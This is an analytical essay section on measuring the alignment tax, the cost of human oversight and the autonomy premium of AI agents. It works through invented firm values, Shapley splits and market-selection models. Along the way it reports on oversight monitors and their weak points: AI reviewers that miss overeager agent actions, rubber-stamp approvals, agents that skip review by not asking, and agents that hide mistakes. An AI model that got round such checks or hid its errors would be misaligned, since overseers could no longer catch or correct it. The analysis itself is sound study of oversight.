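The software firm has three choices with two options each, which makes eight configurations. Measuring one cost means comparing two configurations that differ in a single choice. The table gives an invented net value for each configuration, after paying for computing, staff and errors, with the most cautious one set at 100.

| System | Narrow, reviewed | Narrow, unreviewed | Wide, reviewed | Wide, unreviewed |
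|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 108 | 102 | 127 |
| Unaligned | 102 | 110 | 104 | 130 |

The total gap between the most and least cautious configurations is 130 − 100 = 30. An observer who sees only a careful firm at 100 and a careless one at 130 can't tell which choice caused the gap.

The alignment tax is the difference between the two rows in each column. It is 2 in three of the columns and 3 in the last. The human-oversight cost is the difference between the reviewed and unreviewed columns for the same system and scope. For the aligned system it is 8 at narrow scope (108 − 100) and 25 at wide scope (127 − 102). The autonomy premium is the difference between narrow and wide scope for the same system, with review either present in both or absent from both. For the aligned system it is 2 with review and 19 without.

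Eight configurations make 28 possible pairs, and only 12 of them differ in a single choice. A study comparing a firm that reviews small fixes (100) with one that leaves agents alone on whole projects (127) would find a difference of 27. Treating that difference as the cost of human oversight would give a figure more than three times too high for a firm that only makes small fixes.

Review costs more at wide scope here because engineers run out of hours. Three-week projects pile up on their desks, and the firm gains little from agents that finish projects nobody has approved. Wide scope is therefore worth little until review goes, and review costs little until scope widens. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. Its size for the aligned system is

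127 − 108 − 102 + 100 = 17.

The table also assumes that alignment barely interacts with the other two choices, which may be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 AI systems audit 750 medical cases, deciding for instance whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a CT scan. Two of the systems were right on 72.8 and 72.5 percent of cases when working alone. To reach 76 percent, the slightly better one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases, and the other needed 29.6 percent. These were rival products, so the gap isn't an alignment tax, but the choice of system clearly changed how much review was needed. In simulations, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) likewise found that when two workflows automate the same share of tasks, the one with more errors needs considerably more checking by experts. A more honest system could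 therefore have a positive alignment tax in a firm that reviews nothing and a negative one in a firm that reviews everything.

### Why the split depends on the order

The separate costs do not add up to the total gap. Changing one choice at a time from the most cautious configuration gives gains of 2, 8 and 2 points, which total 12. Restoring one kind of caution at a time from the least cautious configuration gives losses of 3, 26 and 20 points, which total 49. All six numbers are correct, but the smaller sum leaves out the 18 points that appear only when the firm changes several things together, and the larger sum counts those points more than once.

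The parts do add up to 30 if the firm makes the changes one at a time and records the gain at each step. But the firm can make the changes in six different orders, and the size of each part depends on the order.

| Order of the changes | Alignment | Review | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, review, scope | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Alignment, scope, review | 2 | 26 | 2 |
| Review, alignment, scope | 2 | 8 | 20 |
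| Review, scope, alignment | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Scope, alignment, review | 2 | 26 | 2 |
| Scope, review, alignment | 3 | 25 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.3** | **16.8** | **10.8** |

Someone who drops review before widening scope will conclude that scope matters most, and someone who widens scope first will blame review for nearly everything. The same problem comes up in banking, when analysts have to explain why two runs of a forecast differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that every order gives an exact split, and recommends averaging over all of them. This average is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. For each choice *i* it is

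share of *i* = (1/3!) × the sum, over all six orders, of (value just after changing *i* − value just before).

The average divides each interaction equally among the choices that produce it. Review gets 16.8 points, made up of its own 8, half of the 17 it shares with scope, and a third of the one point that appears only when all three choices change. Scope gets 10.8 (2 + 8.5 + 0.3), and alignment gets 2.3 (2 + 0.3).

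*Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) explains that theory gives no reason to prefer any one order, which makes the average a fair way to divide a total. But the average is a poor guide to what a firm will do, because no firm would gain the average of 16.8 by dropping review. A firm at 100 would gain 8, and one at 102 would gain 25.

The average also depends on how finely someone divides the choices. Suppose "scope" were really two decisions, allowing long projects and letting agents spend money, and the 17 points appeared only if the firm made both and also dropped review. Review would then get a third of the 17 instead of half, and its share would fall to about 14, although nothing about the firm had changed. A split of the total gap is therefore worth reporting only alongside the eight values, or as many of them as are known.

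### Where gains in speed belong

Speed gains are the easiest to misattribute, because an agent gets faster both when nobody has to approve its work and when it is allowed to react to events immediately. In most cases, time saved on unchanged tasks can be counted as human-oversight cost, and gains from tasks that review made impossible as autonomy premium.

When a sales tax correction reaches the client four hours sooner because no engineer had to approve it, the firm has reduced its human-oversight cost. When an agent restarts a crashed online shop at three in the morning, while every engineer is asleep, the gain is part of the autonomy premium, because the firm couldn't have done that job at all with review.

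We can use the rule to divide the 17 points that review and scope share. If 6 of them come from jobs like the night restart and 11 from long projects that engineers could have reviewed slowly, review accounts for 8 + 11 = 19 points and scope for 2 + 6 = 8. The remaining 3 points of the total gap are the alignment tax at wide scope without review.

A project that loses money under review is still possible, so its loss counts toward the cost of review. The night restart is also possible with review if the firm can hire a night engineer, whose pay then counts toward the cost of review. Analysts who assume different staffing will classify the same gain differently, so they should state what staffing they assumed.

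### What existing studies compare

For review, the best-known comparison on fixed tasks comes from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used 220 professional tasks that took experts 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster, in roughly 4.5 minutes. If an expert spends 109 minutes checking each result and redoes the 61 percent that are not better than the expert's own work, the average rises to

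4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times faster than the expert alone. The model and the tasks are the same in both calculations, so this is close to a clean comparison, but nobody ran it as an experiment. The 109 minutes is the time that graders took to compare results.

The figure also depends heavily on the reviewer's standards. When other experts re-examined the AI results that had lost to a human's, they rated about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar." An expert who redid only the bad and catastrophic ones would redo at most 18 percent of all tasks and finish about 2.2 times faster than without AI. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) puts the possible speedup at 1.12 to 3.56 times, because repairing a failed draft could take anything from no time to as long as a full redo. GPT-5 is an old model by now,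 but a better model would barely raise the upper limit, which comes almost entirely from the 109 minutes of checking.

The 90-fold figure leaves out the errors that reach the customer. Lijo therefore recommends reporting the time saved together with the extra errors that get through, and dividing the first by the second. This gives the *break-even defect cost*, the cost per error at which the faster method stops being worthwhile. In the earlier example of the software firm, dropping review saved $33.96 per correction in engineers' time, waiting and wrongly rejected work, but let through 2 more bad corrections per 100. The break-even cost is $33.96 / 0.02, or about $1,700. Bad corrections cost that firm $1,000 each, so it did better without review.

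Chatrath and colleagues compare review policies more cheaply by running each agent once, saving the results, and calculating what would have happened if people had checked more or fewer cases. This works only when review comes at the end. If an engineer steps in halfway through a project, the agent acts differently afterwards, so someone has to run the project again.

Studies of the alignment tax mostly compare two models on short questions with nobody checking the answers, as Yoon and colleagues did with their twin models. In the table, that is the difference between 108 and 110. Such comparisons give no information about the two wide columns.

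Jaffe and Sherburn's check, in which Claude Opus 4.8 chose the experiments as well as coding them, comes closest to a clean measurement of the autonomy premium. However, when a human expert chose the experiments, the expert also read every result, so removing the expert also removed some review.

### Why clean comparisons are hard to run

In principle, a firm could measure all of this with a factorial experiment, which assigns tasks to configurations at random. With one aligned system, the experiment needs only four configurations, but it needs many tasks. Lijo calculates that detecting a 10 percent difference in time with data as noisy as METR's trial of developers would take about 1,350 tasks. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 2 percent difference, like the alignment tax in the table, would take roughly 31,000. Firms that can't run such a trial will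 tend to report that the tax is zero.

Agents make one part of this easier, because a firm can give the same fault to an aligned agent and an unaligned one, each starting from a fresh copy of the client's shop, and compare the results directly. A firm can't repeat human review this way, because an engineer who has reviewed a fix can't forget it and review it again. In METR's trial, each developer did each task once, with or without AI, so the data show the average effect but not which tasks AI helped with. Lijo finds that the share of tasks it helped with could be anywhere from 3 to 82 percent.

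No practical trial can measure the risk of rare disasters. By a standard rule that Lijo uses, showing with 95 percent confidence that errors happen less than once in *n* cases takes about 3*n* checked cases with no errors. To show that disasters like the one in the earlier example happen less than once in 100,000 corrections, a firm would need about 300,000 corrections with no such disaster, which would take 60 years at 5,000 corrections a year. The cost of review measured in any real study therefore leaves out disasters, and a manager has to account for them by judgment.

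### The configurations that almost nobody sees

Without an experiment, analysts have to rely on what firms already do, and firms tend to change review and scope together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at millions of interactions with its models, many of them through the coding agent Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it. Among customers who built their own agents, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones.

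Anthropic also reports that between August and December its staff's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models improved during those months and the staff became more practiced, so the figures can't show whether more supervision would have helped or harmed the same work.

Comparing people who review an agent's work with people who don't also means partly comparing two kinds of developer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that the autonomy they grant varies much more between developers than between kinds of work. Even for testing, 12 percent supervised closely.

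Some configurations labeled "reviewed" also get no real review. Claude Code users accept 93 percent of its requests for approval, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people approve without reading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted among the rest. A study that skips these checks may be comparing two unreviewed configurations, in which case it would find that review has almost no cost or effect.

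Thorough review at wide scope (102 in the table) is therefore rare. Without that figure, an analyst may assume that review lowers value by the same amount at every scope. The analyst would then use 100, 108 and 127 to estimate the missing figure as 127 − 8 = 119, which is 17 points too high, and advise a firm to take on whole projects and keep its reviewers. Doing so would gain the firm almost nothing.

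Even fewer measurements exist for the unaligned row, at least for the strongest systems. Only the makers of those systems could build an unaligned version, and letting it run whole projects unchecked would create the danger the caution is meant to prevent. The 130 in the table, on which the total gap depends, is the value people are least likely ever to measure.

### A model that stops to ask

Developers train some agents to stop and ask before a risky step. This sounds like alignment because the system does the asking, but it also sounds like oversight because a person has to answer.

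Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game between an agent and a person. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and at the same moment the person either trusts it or oversees it. The underlying agent, which proposes the actions, never changes. The person can replace an action or shut the agent down only if the agent asked and the person was overseeing. Both players get the same reward:

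*R* = −λ × [unsafe action] − *c*(ask) × [agent asks] − *c*(over) × [person oversees],

where each bracket is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. In a small test world the researchers set λ at 50 and both costs at 0.1. Bringing in the person costs 0.2, so it pays whenever the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2 / 50, or 0.4 percent. On an invented route of 100 steps, 4 of which would be unsafe, an agent that never asks loses 200, one that always asks loses 20, and one that asks only at the 4 dangerous steps loses 0.8.

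Overman and Bayati then trained two language models to play the game on everyday tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One model, the agent, learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The other played the person but doesn't get tired as a person would, so the result shows that such coordination can be learned but doesn't measure the human-oversight cost with real people.

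A firm can split the cost of asking into human-oversight cost and alignment tax by automatically answering every question with "go ahead." The expense that disappears is human-oversight cost, including the person's time and the wait for an answer. In the model, this covers both *c*(over) and *c*(ask), which Overman and Bayati describe as the mental effort of being asked. The expense that remains, such as the computing spent on writing questions, belongs to the alignment tax. The full comparison needs an agent that asks and an otherwise identical one that doesn't, each run with a person answering and with the automatic reply.

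An agent that asks at the right moments needs much less review than one that asks about everything, as the drop from 20 to 0.8 shows. Its alignment tax could therefore be negative in a firm where someone answers and slightly positive where nobody does. But the person in this game can't intervene unless the agent asks, so if the agent misjudges a risk and doesn't ask, that step gets no review, even if the owner describes the whole arrangement as supervised.

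The person's corrections can also make the work worse. Overman and Bayati prove that if each correction loses at most ε in task performance, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. With their γ of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, the limit is 10, the entire reward for reaching the goal in their test world, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks. These losses count toward human-oversight cost because they come from the person's choices.

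Many of a real agent's stops have nothing to do with review. When Anthropic sorted the reasons that Claude Code stopped, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches, 12 percent were to request missing passwords or access, and only 11 percent were to get approval for an action. The requests for passwords or access come from the agent's narrow scope, so counting them as oversight would overstate the cost of oversight.

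### An AI reviewer in place of a person

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a restricted area of the computer and needs approval to do anything outside it. A second AI agent can now give that approval instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," since the review changes while the first agent's limits stay fixed.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that 720 of a typical 10,000 actions needed approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7, and the coding agent stopped to ask a person only 3 times. The researchers also report that waiting for people had often made long background sessions impossible. By the speed rule, the value of those sessions belongs to scope, even though only the reviewer changed.

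Replacing a human reviewer with a machine both removes a person and adds a machine, and the machine's effect can be large. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 code changes at three levels of effort. Every combination of model and effort level accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong changes. Overall, the models rejected 41 percent of the wrong changes and about 9 percent of the right ones, at an average of 4 cents per review.

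With those rates and the invented costs from the earlier example, an AI reviewer would save the software firm about $12 per correction, whereas an engineer cost it $14. Replacing the engineer with the AI is worth $26, of which only $14 is human-oversight cost. The estimate is rough because the 55 wrong changes had all passed an ordinary set of tests, and for 32 of them it is doubtful that the original request required what the stricter tests checked.

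The cleaner comparison keeps the AI reviewer in both setups and adds or removes only the person. The AI has already caught some of the errors the engineer would have found, so each correction the engineer makes costs more, about $22 if the engineer still catches half of the remaining errors. As AI reviewers spread, the measured cost of human oversight will tend to rise even if people review as they did before.

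The cost of the AI reviewer itself belongs to the alignment tax when its job is to stop an agent from going beyond what its user wants. Otherwise it is a cost of ordinary quality control. The reviewer can also perform poorly. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions but misses 17 percent of overeager ones (in a sample of only 52), and Anthropic says it does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer that was told the drafts were wrong 3 percent of the time, when the true rate was 30 percent, made about 7 fewer checks out of 9 and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. A study should therefore report how many errors the AI reviewer catches, not only that the firm has one.

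### A legal ban on a use

A ban removes configurations from the table without changing the others. Suppose the firm uses an aligned system on whole projects without review, at 127, and a new law forbids agents to run whole projects. The best legal configuration for that system is now narrow and unreviewed, at 108, so the firm loses 19, which is the autonomy premium without review. Like the loss from a misuse filter, this loss isn't an alignment tax, because the firm would lose about as much with an unaligned system.

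If the law instead let agents run whole projects but required an engineer to approve all their work, including small fixes, the firm's best choice would be worth 102, a loss of 25. In this example, the duty to review costs the firm more than the ban, though the ban sounds stricter. If the duty covered only whole projects, the firm could go back to unreviewed small fixes and lose 19, as under the ban. A ban combined with a duty to review everything would cost 27, far less than the sum of the two separate losses (19 + 25 = 44). A firm that already kept its agents to small, reviewed fixes would lose nothing under any of these laws.

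A ban also makes the autonomy premium harder to measure, because it removes the wide configurations from the data. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide after California barred them, so any estimate of what freeways were worth to the company has to use trips from before November 2026.

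## How confusing the three distorts estimates of selection pressure

The competition argument is about market share, but the table of configurations gives only net values. A careless firm with a net value of 130 has an advantage over a careful one with 100, but whether the careful firm is gone in five years or still trading in fifty depends on how that advantage turns into growth.

### From net value to market share

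Suppose cautious firms hold half of a market and careless firms the other half. The odds of carelessness, meaning the careless share divided by the cautious share, are then 1. If careless firms grow by a factor *g* relative to cautious ones in each period, the odds also grow by *g* in each period:

odds after *t* periods = starting odds × *g*^*t*.

When the cautious share has dropped to 10 percent, the odds are 90/10, or 9. Getting there takes

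*t* = ln 9 / ln *g* ≈ 2.2 / ln *g*

periods. The earlier examples of careless firms that needed 240 or 24 years to take over a market use the same formula.

The simplest assumption about growth is that firms reinvest everything, so each firm's growth factor is proportional to its net value. Then *g* is the ratio of two net values, and a period is the time a firm needs to turn its earnings into new business, perhaps a year. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the continuous version of this rule, the replicator equation, to groups of traders. Traders in that model don't have to work out the best strategy, because capital and imitators move toward strategies that have paid well.

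Applied to the software firm's table, the model gives these times for the cautious share to fall from 50 to 10 percent.

| Caution that the rivals drop | Net values | Rivals' advantage | Periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 130 against 100 | 30% | 8 |
| Review, at wide scope | 127 against 102 | 24.5% | 10 |
| Narrow scope, without review | 127 against 108 | 17.6% | 14 |
| Review, at narrow scope | 108 against 100 | 8% | 29 |
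| Alignment, at wide scope without review | 130 against 127 | 2.4% | 94 |
| Narrow scope, with review | 102 against 100 | 2% | 111 |

The net values are invented, so the times only illustrate the method. With real measurements, small gaps would make the estimated time very sensitive to error, because time varies inversely with the logarithm of *g*. An alignment tax of 3 points takes 94 periods to work, while a tax of 1 point would take 285 and a tax of 5 points would take 56. Estimates of the tax from different studies often differ by more than these examples do.

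A forecast of 94 periods is also worthless if technology, laws and customers will have changed many times by then. If conditions stay roughly the same for 20 periods, careless firms need an advantage of 9^(1/20) − 1, or about 11.6 percent per period, to cut the cautious share from 50 to 10 percent in that time. In the table, the cost of review at wide scope and the cost of narrow scope without review both reach that level, but the alignment tax would have to be about 15 points instead of 3 to do so.

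In a market of fully cautious firms, a firm gains less than 11.6 percent by only dropping review or only widening scope, but 27 percent by doing both. Selection pressure therefore appears once some firm has done both, and an analyst who studied the market earlier would have found little sign of it.

### Traits that travel together

Firms choose several kinds of caution together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each. Biologists have the same difficulty with animal traits. If small birds have short tails, a storm that kills small birds also raises the average tail length of the survivors. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) introduced a way to separate the effect of a trait from the effects of traits correlated with it.

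They distinguish two quantities. The *selection differential* *s* of a trait is the difference between its average after selection and its average before. The *selection gradient* β is the change in relative fitness that goes with the trait when the other measured traits stay the same. The two are linked by

*s*ᵢ = β₁*P*ᵢ₁ + β₂*P*ᵢ₂ + … + βₙ*P*ᵢₙ,

where *P*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly traits *i* and *j* vary together. A trait with a gradient of zero can still have a large differential if it varies together with a trait that matters. To find the gradients, the researcher solves these equations for β, which amounts to a multiple regression of fitness on all the traits at once.

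Lande and Arnold measured selection on 94 bugs collected along the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 alive and 55 dead. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, gives the figures in standard deviations. The gradient for the size of the thorax, the middle section of the body, was +0.58, so a larger thorax helped a bug survive. But the differential was −0.06, so the survivors had very slightly smaller thoraxes than the population had before the storm. This happened because longer wings reduced survival (a gradient of −0.74) and wing length had a correlation of 0.71 with thorax size. Multiplying the two gives −0.53, which cancels nearly all of the thorax's own advantage. Two other traits account for the rest of the difference.

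Selection can also change a trait that gives no advantage itself. When drought killed most of the finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major in 1977, heavier birds and birds with deeper beaks survived better because they could crack large seeds. Average beak length rose too. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* reports no evidence that beak length affected survival, and suggests that it may have risen only because it was correlated with body weight and beak depth.

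Misalignment could be the beak length of the AI market. Take 100 firms of equal size, all with agents at wide scope, and suppose the alignment tax is exactly zero. Fifty firms review their agents' work and are worth 102 each. The other fifty do not and are worth 127. Unaligned systems are common among the firms that skip review (40 of the 50) and rare among those that review (10 of the 50). The average firm with an unaligned system is then worth

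(10 × 102 + 40 × 127) / 50 = 122,

and the average firm with an aligned one 107. An analyst who compared the averages would report an alignment tax of 15 points where there is none. Comparing only firms with the same review policy would give the right answer.

That comparison is possible because some firms in the example mix the two. If every firm that dropped review also bought an unaligned system, the equations would have no unique solution, and no statistical technique could show which choice had helped. The method also can't account for unmeasured traits. Firms that skip review may also have better managers or newer software, and a regression that left these out would credit their effects to skipping review. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, recounts forty years of debate among biologists about how far such regressions reveal causes.

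### Misalignment that nobody selected

In the example with a tax of zero, misalignment spreads even though competition doesn't favor it. The firms that skip review grow 24.5 percent faster per period and hold about 90 percent of the market after ten periods. Four fifths of them use unaligned systems, so the unaligned share rises from 50 to 74 percent and keeps climbing toward 80.

One reason to expect such a correlation is that firms buy AI as a package. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that customers usually pay for a whole service, which includes the model, the software that runs it, tools, search and contractual guarantees. A manager who picks a coding agent because it works overnight without asking questions also gets whatever alignment its model has. If developers who build for unattended work put less effort into alignment,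 demand for that convenience will spread models that received less alignment work. The correlation could also run the other way, since a firm that plans to skip review has a good reason to buy the most trustworthy system.

Misalignment can also spread with no correlation, through faults that nobody corrects. Suppose that updates or new tools make 2 percent of aligned systems go wrong in each period. If nobody checks, half of them will have gone wrong after about 34 periods. If reviewers find and fix half of the faulty systems in each period, the faulty share settles at

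0.02 / (0.02 + 0.50) ≈ 4 percent.

Competition, like human review, limits the spread of faulty systems when they hurt the firms that use them, but less than one might hope. If firms with faulty systems grow 5 percent more slowly, and 2 percent of sound systems go wrong in each period, the faulty share settles at 2/5, or 40 percent. At that level, firms with faulty systems lose market share as fast as new faults appear. If the growth disadvantage is 2 percent or less, the faulty share rises until it covers the whole market. The disadvantage could easily be that small when the damage falls on clients, who may never trace it to the agent.

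Lo and Zhao show that selection can favor aligned systems if people are more likely to restore the ones that have benefited them, but this requires people to be able to tell which systems have done so.

### Five errors

The most common mistake is to attribute the whole gap to misalignment and conclude that aligned AI cannot compete. In the share model, this implies that the aligned share will fall to 10 percent in about 8 periods, whereas the alignment tax alone would take 94. The mistake also misdirects effort. If researchers eliminated the alignment tax, so that an aligned system was worth as much as an unaligned one in every configuration, the total gap would shrink only from 130 against 100 to 130 against 102. The cautious share would then fall to 10 percent in 9.1 periods instead of 8.4.

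Waiting time is easy to count twice. The 25 points for review at wide scope and the 19 points for scope without review both include the 17 points that come from agents waiting for a person. Adding both figures to an alignment tax of 3 points gives a gap of 47 points instead of the true 30, which lowers the forecast from 8.4 periods to 5.7.

A near-zero alignment tax can lead readers to underestimate the competitive pressure to remove human oversight. Some of the experiments described earlier found that safety training lowered a model's scores by a point or two, or raised them, but this doesn't show whether firms will keep people in charge. In the table, a firm with a perfectly aligned system still gains 27 percent by dropping review and widening scope, and its cautious rivals would fall to a tenth of the market in about 9 periods. The systems that took over would be trying to do what their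 owners wanted, but nobody would be checking their work.

Treating a one-time cost as a recurring one also distorts estimates of selection pressure. Suppose a careful firm spends a tenth of one period's value on aligning its agents. It grows less in that period, so its share falls from 50 to 47 percent against an otherwise equal rival and stays there. If an analyst enters the same 10 percent as a recurring cost, the model predicts a share of 11 percent after 20 periods. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* treats the development tax as a cost paid once per model. A developer that releases a new model every five periods and pays a tenth of a period's value each time falls between these two cases. It loses about 2 percent per period on average, and its share would take about 104 periods to fall to 10 percent.

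Delays are also one-time costs. A company that would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year and loses six weeks of growth ends up about 3 percent smaller than its rival. If the two started out equal, its share falls from 50 to 49 percent. A delay does lasting damage only if it causes further delays, or if a rival uses the lead to shut others out.

Finally, an analyst may measure a cost at one scope and apply it at another. Applying the cost of review on small fixes to whole projects gives reviewed projects a value of 119. At that value, reviewing firms would take about 34 periods to fall to a tenth of the market, when they would really take 10. The reverse mistake is about as large. An analyst who finds a cost of 25 points on whole projects and assumes it for small fixes would expect the fall to take 8 periods, when it would take 29.

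Some of these errors exaggerate the danger and others understate it, so a skeptic can't correct a published estimate just by lowering it. Attributing everything to misalignment, counting delays twice and treating one-time costs as permanent make competition look harsher than it is. Inferring from a small alignment tax that there is little pressure makes it look milder, and carrying a figure from one scope to another can do either. The same writer can make both kinds of error, first taking the 30-point gap as proof that the alignment tax is too high to bear, then dismissing the whole problem when a study finds that the tax is small, even though the human-oversight cost hasn't changed.

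### Better firms that don't grow faster

All of these times assume that an advantage compounds, so that a firm worth 127 outgrows a firm worth 102 every year. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested something close to this assumption by checking whether firms with more value added per worker than others in their industry increased their sales faster. Their data covered 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007.

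A firm's productivity relative to its industry explained almost none of the differences in growth. Changes in that relative productivity mattered more. A firm that raised its productivity by 1 percent relative to its industry typically grew about 0.2 percentage points faster that year. If the firm then only held its new position, an opposite effect of similar size canceled the gain. Even so, all the productivity measures together accounted for only 14 to 19 percent of the variation in growth in a typical industry. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States than in Germany and France.

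If AI markets worked like this, dropping review at wide scope would raise a firm's relative sales once, by about 4.5 percent. Firms that kept reviewing would fall from 50 percent of the market to 49 percent and stay there, instead of falling to 10 percent in ten periods. That difference is far larger than any of the five errors.

This evidence has limits. The data could not separate firms that closed from firms with missing records, so the analysis covers only survivors and misses closures, where selection is harshest. Value added per worker is also not the same as net value. And the industries studied were not undergoing a change like the arrival of AI agents, which can open much wider gaps than a manufacturer usually faces. On the other hand, sales and value added both depend on revenue, so growth and productivity would move together even if customers ignored productivity. The true effect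 of a productivity gain could therefore be smaller than 0.2.

Greater efficiency seems to raise a firm's profits more than its growth. Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, reports that in large samples of Italian and French industrial firms, differences in efficiency led mainly to lasting differences in profitability and had little relation to growth. A firm with a cost that its rivals avoid can therefore keep its customers and earn less, for as long as its owners accept the lower profits. Lower profits can cover a small cost much more easily than a large one. Suppose the software firm normally pays its owners 10 points a year. It can cover an alignment tax of 3 by paying them 7, but it can't cover 25 points of review at wide scope without borrowing.

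### Copying without shrinking

Weak selection among firms is less reassuring because firms copy one another. Dosi and colleagues also split each industry's productivity growth into improvements inside firms and shifts of workers toward better firms. The shifts contributed about 10 percent of growth in the typical French industry, 9 percent in the American, 6 percent in the British and slightly less than zero in the German. Improvements inside firms contributed nearly all the rest.

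*Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) found the same pattern among American car dealers, who chose better among the contracts open to them where competition was stiffer. The effect was about as large among the dealers who stayed in business (0.184) as in the full sample (0.176), so the closure of bad dealers can't explain it. The dealers seem to have learned, whereas economists have long defended the assumption that firms maximize profit by saying that the others go bankrupt. In American retailing in the 1990s, by contrast, new stores replaced old ones, but a software firm can change its code review policy more easily than a shop can change its size and location.

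The share model can also describe copying if it counts the share of firms with a practice rather than the share of sales. But then *g* depends on how quickly managers notice that a rival is doing better and why they think it is, so the five errors affect *g* itself as well as estimates of it. If the manager of a firm that makes only small fixes reads that human review costs 25 points, the manager will expect dropping it to gain the firm far more than the actual 8 points. A firm might also copy a successful rival's entire setup, including an unaligned system that contributed nothing to the rival's success.

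### What buyers of AI do about small gaps

It should be hard for an AI model with a disadvantage to survive in the market. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, customers can switch models almost instantly. Leike suspected that a 10 percent alignment tax might be prohibitive for products sold this way.

The best available measurement, which covers only price, points to a one-time loss of market share rather than a continuing one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that host the same open model, so differences in price between them don't reflect differences in the model. Its preferred estimate of the price elasticity is −1.11, which means that a company charging 10 percent more handles about 10 percent fewer tokens. If two companies start with equal shares, the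 one that raises its price by 10 percent goes from 50 to 47 percent. The estimate comes from day-to-day changes in price, however, and customers may take longer than that to move. Part of the response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which often chooses the host and takes price into account.

Between different models, price seems to matter less. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that models priced 10 percent lower are used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. This correlation understates price sensitivity because better models cost more and attract more users. Demirer and colleagues compared models with similar test scores and found open models 87 to 90 percent cheaper than closed ones, whose makers keep the parameters secret. Even so, open models' share of tokens rose only from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, and it was back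 at 25 percent by December.

Customers stay with a model for several reasons. Taboga lists stored conversations, permissions, connections to other software and tests tuned to one model's behavior, all of which customers have to rebuild if they switch. Early adopters of a model that solved a problem for them are especially loyal. *State of AI* found that about 40 percent of some early groups were still using their model in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. Customers also disagree about which model is better. Caoui (2025) analyzed blind comparisons of answers from different models and found that perceived quality closely follows benchmark scores, but that tastes in tone, length and formatting differ a great deal. An alignment tax of 2 percent could easily go unnoticed next to differences in style between models.

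New models, however, spread very fast. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that use of a new model jumps and then levels off within weeks. According to Demirer and colleagues, none of the ten most-used models in December 2025 existed that February. Much of this turnover comes from users switching between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its users came mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious loss to other companies' models. Selection among versions can thus be fast while selection among companies is slow. This matters for alignment because a company's successive models can differ in how well aligned they are.

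Selection among companies isn't always slow, either. Taboga estimates how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to the closed models of the four leading American developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | Total (trillion tokens) | Four leading developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

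In the first year, the odds moved against the four developers by about 1 percent a month. In the next six months they moved by about 33 percent a month, a rate that would cut a 50 percent share to 10 percent in about eight months. Open models had been far cheaper all along, so the price gap alone can't explain the change. Some open models probably became good enough for more kinds of work, and the existing price gap then began to matter. If so, a cost of caution could have no visible effect on market share for years and then shift it quickly.

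OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers and app makers who like to shop around, so the figures are weak evidence about buyers such as a bank with a three-year contract. The four developers' traffic rose almost fortyfold in eighteen months, but their share fell by nearly two thirds. A careful company can likewise have a record year while losing most of its influence over how the world uses AI.

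None of these studies measured alignment, review or scope. Customers can read a price on a web page, but they need months of use to find out whether an agent hides its mistakes. They therefore probably respond less to a small alignment gap than to a price gap of the same size, so firms would lose little from a small alignment tax and gain little from a negative one.

### Rules and liability

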